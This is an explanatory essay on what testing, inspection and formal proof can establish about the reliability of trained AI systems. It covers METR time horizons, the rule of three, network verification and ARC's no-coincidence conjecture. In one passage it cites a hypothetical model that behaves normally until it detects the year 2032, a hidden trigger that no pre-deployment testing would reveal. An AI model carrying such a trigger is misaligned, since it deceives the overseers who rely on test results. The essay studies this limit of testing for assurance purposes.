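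Researchers asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds on 80% of its tasks is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. The ability to tell successes from failures has improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the GAIA benchmark, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user may therefore have a fair idea of how many answers are wrong without knowing which ones to check.

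The newest models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, an error in arithmetic far simpler than anything in the Olympiad. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge these violations, so the counts may contain errors.

Mistakes in the tests make low error rates hard to measure, because a model that gives the right answer can be marked wrong if the answer key is faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found faults in the other 24. On the reduced set, every model's accuracy rose and its confidence generally became a better guide to whether it was right, but its consistency did not reliably improve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7.

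### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures both ability and reliability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and has the model attempt them. It then fits an S-shaped curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%.

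On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks that take human experts 4 hours 49 minutes, and about 80% of the time on tasks that take them 27 minutes. Tasks had to be less than a tenth as long for the model's failure rate to fall from one in two to one in five.

The gap widens quickly as the required success rate rises. A 50% success rate means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. On the kind of curve METR uses, each fourfold increase in the odds divides the task length by the same factor, here nearly 11. A success rate of about 94% (16 to 1) would therefore correspond to tasks of two and a half minutes, and about 98.5% (64 to 1) to tasks of 14 seconds. METR did not measure these last two figures, and the real success rate on very short tasks may not follow the curve. Still, they show that a 50% horizon is a poor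 guide to work where nearly every result has to be right.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether the model has a 50% chance of solving each task of that length, or always solves half of them and always fails the other half.

Since then, METR (2026) has re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the new estimates were generally within the old uncertainty ranges. A few weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less (METR, 2026). Comparing an 80% horizon from the old tasks with a 50% horizon from the new ones would therefore be misleading.

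The newest models are near the limit of what the method can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. METR can keep measuring the 80% horizon for longer because it falls on shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is also more relevant to anyone who plans to hand over work without checking all of it, though it still allows one failure in five.

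## What can be established about a machine whose insides nobody planned

A few dozen tasks are enough to expose a machine that fails one time in five, but it is much harder to show that a machine fails only one time in a million. Anyone who wants that much assurance can test the machine's answers, inspect its insides, or try to prove mathematically what it will do.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine is wrong in a fraction p of all cases, and a tester draws n cases at random. The chance that the machine passes all n is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The largest p left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

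| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

A thousand computers could finish the last row in 35 days, but someone would need a way to mark three billion answers. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Developers usually repair the fault instead, but the repaired machine is a new one, so strictly the count restarts from zero.

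The 5% matters for machines found by search. If a search produces 1,000 candidates that are each wrong in one case per thousand, about 50 of them will pass 3,000 tests by luck. The bound therefore applies only to tests that played no part in choosing the machine.

### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose a flight computer may fail at most once in a billion hours. To show this by testing, the rule of three requires it to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running together would still need 342 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the level life-critical software needs.

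Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the record of failures and repairs, but they found that these models still need far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and the system takes a majority vote. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But confirming that joint failures are that rare takes billions of hours of testing.

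*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged a similar limit in 1993 for software that needs ultra-high dependability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

A clean test record alone is weak evidence that a machine will stay free of errors over a long future. If a tester begins by treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n successes and no failures, the chance of another n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half for large n. To justify better odds over a long future, the tester needs some other knowledge of the machine.

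### Tests that don't match use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the machine will meet in use. Suppose a machine passes 3,000 tests, which gives a bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If 1% of the cases in use are of a kind that the tests never included, and the machine gets all of those wrong, its failure rate could be 1.1%. Including 30 such cases among the 3,000 tests would help only a little, because the bound for that kind alone would still be about 10%.

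*Low probability estimation* describes an extreme example from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which tries to predict what neural networks will do from their internal structure. He imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of tests before then would reveal the problem unless testers thought to fake the date.

### What design records add

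None of this depends on how the machine was made. Butler and Finelli wrote about software that people had designed, and a hand-written program that has passed 3,000 random tests has the same 0.1% bound on its failure rate as a trained network that has passed them.

Besides test results, engineers can usually give a reason to expect a machine to work in untested cases, as with the carry in a 64-bit adder. Their records list what each part should do and under what conditions, so others can check the parts separately and compare the machine with the plan. Checkers can use the records to decide what to look for, but the records alone are not evidence that the machine works, since it may differ from the plan.

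Formal methods help most when engineers plan for checking from the start. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is practical only for systems designed for it, with few interacting parts and failures that are simple to model. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, recommend techniques that engineers can describe completely in mathematics over more powerful or flexible ones that they can assess only by simulation and testing. Companies that train large neural networks have made the opposite choice, which has given their networks abilities that nobody knows how to design.

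### Wolfram's argument against explanation

Inspection could make up for the missing records if a trained network has a procedure that people can discover. Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, doubts that it usually does. He studied grids in which one of two simple rules, chosen separately for each position, computes each cell from nearby cells in the row above. He wanted a pattern that started from a single black cell and died out after exactly 50 rows. His program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept each change unless it made the result worse.

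The search succeeded, and different runs found different solutions. Most of them had no mechanism Wolfram could identify, and he says they just "happen to work". He could easily build a simple solution by placing one copy of the second rule in the right spot, but random changes did not normally find it. Grids he evolved to calculate a simple mathematical function looked just as disorderly.

Wolfram explains this by what he calls computational irreducibility. For many systems, he argues, nobody can predict the outcome with less work than running every step. Training selects whatever complicated behaviour fits the examples. He expects people to find limited pockets of simpler behaviour in trained networks, but no general account of how the networks work.

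Wolfram's pictures are good evidence that selection can produce a working machine with no obvious plan, but weaker evidence that no explanation exists. Networks that do multiplication also looked disorderly until researchers described the numbers in the right terms. The 50-row task also doesn't favor a general method, because it involves a single starting pattern and anything that happens to last 50 rows succeeds. The type of search matters too. On a similar task, Wolfram started from a uniform grid, tried every possible single change and made the best one each time, which led to a solution he calls very "mechanical".

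Trust may also require less than a full explanation. Multiplying two large even numbers takes many steps, but anyone can see at once that the product is even. Similarly, an inspector might establish that a machine never does a particular harmful thing, even if the inspector can't predict its other outputs.

### What inspection has established so far

Researchers have found general procedures in small networks that do modular addition, so Wolfram's description does not fit every trained network. It better fits the narrow arithmetic rules in Llama 3, because nothing guarantees that they combine correctly.

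Even a partial explanation can make testing more efficient. For example, someone who knows that a network adds by the Pizza method can test pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on several circles at once. A random sample might miss these pairs.

Finding a sound procedure in a machine doesn't rule out a second one that takes over in unusual cases. An inspector may also dismiss a part that matters, as anyone would have dismissed the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit. Most cryptographers believe someone could disguise a program so well that no practical inspection would reveal more than its outputs do.

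### Why proofs about networks are hard

A proof can cover every case in a stated range, including those nobody has tried. But finding one can be extremely hard, even for simple networks. Because a network's units can act as NAND gates, it is easy to turn any logic puzzle with true/false unknowns into a network that outputs 1 when its inputs solve the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Proving that the network never outputs 1 means proving that the puzzle has no solution. With every known method, the work grows exponentially with the puzzle's size for some kinds of puzzle, and most computer scientists think no method avoids this.

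Networks that take continuous inputs have a similar problem. If we fix which ReLUs pass on their totals and which output 0, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 ReLUs could have up to 2^300 such combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

These are worst cases, and many particular networks are easier. Verifiers can save work by calculating a range of possible values for each unit instead of checking every combination, but these ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose two units always hold the same number, which is between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

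Most verification work has therefore addressed local questions, such as whether any small change to one picture could alter the network's label for it. A proof for one picture of a 7 gives no guarantee about other pictures of a 7. Some researchers accept less than certainty. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes a method for finding which inputs lead to a given output. The method's guarantees hold with high probability, because exact calculation is impractical and existing methods failed to scale to the paper's harder tasks.

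### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a network is over its whole range of inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so they could run each network on all of them. They then looked for shorter proofs that used what they knew about the networks' insides.

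The networks share a simple method. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. The largest number therefore usually receives most of the attention, and the network copies it to the output.

One of the shorter proofs uses the way attention mixes the contributions of different numbers. For the list 5, 17, 63, 20, it checks only simpler lists in which 63 is still the largest number, 20 is still the last, and at most one other number from the original list appears. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple descriptions, such as "larger numbers get more attention". To stay valid, they must assume that whatever the descriptions leave out has the worst possible effect on the network's answer.

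| What the proof relies on | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Running every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| How attention mixes the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, that larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining the unexplained parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks were right 99.92% of the time regardless of the proof, and the lower figures are what the researchers could guarantee with less calculation. With ten numbers per list, there would be about 10^18 possible lists, far too many to run the networks on, but the work for the second proof grows only with the square of the list's length.

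Proofs of similar length guaranteed higher accuracy for networks that more closely matched the simple description of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks in general, since a vague or wrong explanation won't produce a short proof with a strong guarantee.

The main obstacle was the small part of each network that the researchers couldn't explain. When they simplified several tables of weights separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, researchers won't be able to produce proofs about larger networks unless they accept arguments about what is likely instead of what is certain.

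### An attempt on a language model

Gross and colleagues had to work out proofs by hand for one kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of features from one shared list, with only a few active at a time.

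The proof limits the error one layer at a time. The error after each layer is at most the previous layer's error multiplied by the most that the current layer could magnify it, plus any new error in the crosscoder's description. If every layer could double an error, an initial error of 0.01 could exceed 10 after ten more layers, even with no new errors.

The method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of ordinary units in a model of about 33 million weights that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. Features that act on the same unit at once were a major source of error. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature activity at a unit. The researchers raised this share to 60% by penalising such overlaps in training, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder described the model. This should make a proof easier, but nobody has yet used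 the method to prove anything useful about how a complete language model behaves.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

If Wolfram is right, some machines work without any explanation short enough to use. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center published a precise conjecture that suggests otherwise, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper starts from Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

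The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Their gates never lose information, so each output comes from exactly one input. A circuit has the surprising property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2^n), or about 10^−455,000.

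Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and anyone can see this from its gates. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some such explanation. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a hint, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short hint makes the program accept
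- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no hint makes it accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the hint grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit.

A hint is weaker than a proof, because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Then only the 2^n settings of the middle n bits matter, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of producing the final zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability of about 37%. The program must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and may accept the others too.

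The researchers first considered the property of always outputting 1 in ordinary circuits. This property turned out to be unsurprising, because many deep random circuits compute constants, as Fink's calculations also show. A checker could also do well without any hint by trying a few random inputs.

### Reasons for and against

The best reason to believe the conjecture is a counting argument. Under one method the Alignment Research Center suggests for building random circuits, a circuit for n = 20 has 400 layers of 20 gates, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits. If each had only a 10^−455,000 chance of having property P, we wouldn't expect any to have it by luck. Any circuit that does have it must therefore have it because of some kind of structure.

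But the counting doesn't show that this structure has a short description a fast program can check. The Alignment Research Center infers this from mathematicians' experience that outrageous coincidences usually have reasons. That experience may be biased, because mathematicians tend to study highly structured objects. Wolfram's examples suggest that other objects may have properties with no reason simpler than the full calculation.

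If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim that most computer scientists reject. That claim means that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short, checkable proof that it has none. The weaker version may still be true, because a checker that has to reject only 99% of random circuits can look for signs of structure instead of settling every case.

Nobody has proved or disproved the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The Alignment Research Center thinks that even if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are probably too weak to prove it. Finding a checker that seems to work might provide better evidence. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one additional assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Evidence against those versions would therefore also cast doubt on the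 original conjecture or on the assumption.

### Estimating rare failures from structure

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more practical central goal of using a machine's structure to predict its average behaviour at least as well as random tests can. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a disaster happens only when three conditions hold together, each with a chance of one in a million. If the structure shows that they are independent, the chance of disaster is 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, while waiting to see a disaster would take about 10^18. Butler and Finelli objected that tests can't establish independence at such low rates, so the evidence for it has to come from the structure.

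*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for networks with random weights. It calculates how the typical size and spread of the units' activity change from layer to layer, without running any test inputs. With about as much computing as 5,695 random tests, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. By the rule of three, 5,695 tests with no failures could only show that the probability was below about one in 1,900.

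The result doesn't yet extend to trained networks, because the method depends on the weights being random. On random networks with eight hidden layers, the method's most detailed version did worse than sampling. *Low probability estimation* reports that in earlier experiments on small transformers, methods that used the models' insides beat plain random sampling but lost to more sophisticated kinds of testing.

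Analyzing a trained network requires a way to describe the structure that training added. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The group plans to record the structure as it forms during training. Such a record would serve some of the purposes of an engineer's design records, but it might be as large as the network and unreadable to people, in which case a program would have to use it.

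### What the conjecture would mean for trained networks

If the conjecture is true, it would support the belief that a network's surprisingly good performance has a structural explanation, but it would not show how to find that explanation. The explanation might not be reassuring either, since the network might score well by using a large collection of shortcuts. Researchers who discovered this would know why the network succeeded on the tested cases, and perhaps where it would fail.

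If the conjecture is false, some circuits have an astonishing property that no short hint can account for. The Alignment Research Center says this could lead it to stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense. But trained networks might still have explanations, because training leaves evidence of how they developed. The conjecture could also be false because of a flaw in its wording unrelated to explanations.

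### Which ground is enough for which use

How much assurance someone needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on whether a person, or a program such as a proof assistant, can catch it.

| Ground for trust | Low-stakes use | Output that someone can check | High-stakes output that nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Enough if an error rate of about 3/n is acceptable and the tests resemble real use | Shows how often the machine will produce something usable, while the check decides whether to accept each output | Enough only if the acceptable error rate is high enough to test for and real use will match the tests |
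| Inspection | Helps to find faults, but is rarely necessary | Helps to improve the machine, but isn't needed to accept an output | Can justify more tests or a refusal to use the machine, but today's partial explanations of large networks don't justify trust on their own |
| Proof about the machine | Rarely worth the effort | Unnecessary if the check is sound | Enough for the exact property and range of inputs it covers, but so far available only for small networks or narrow properties |
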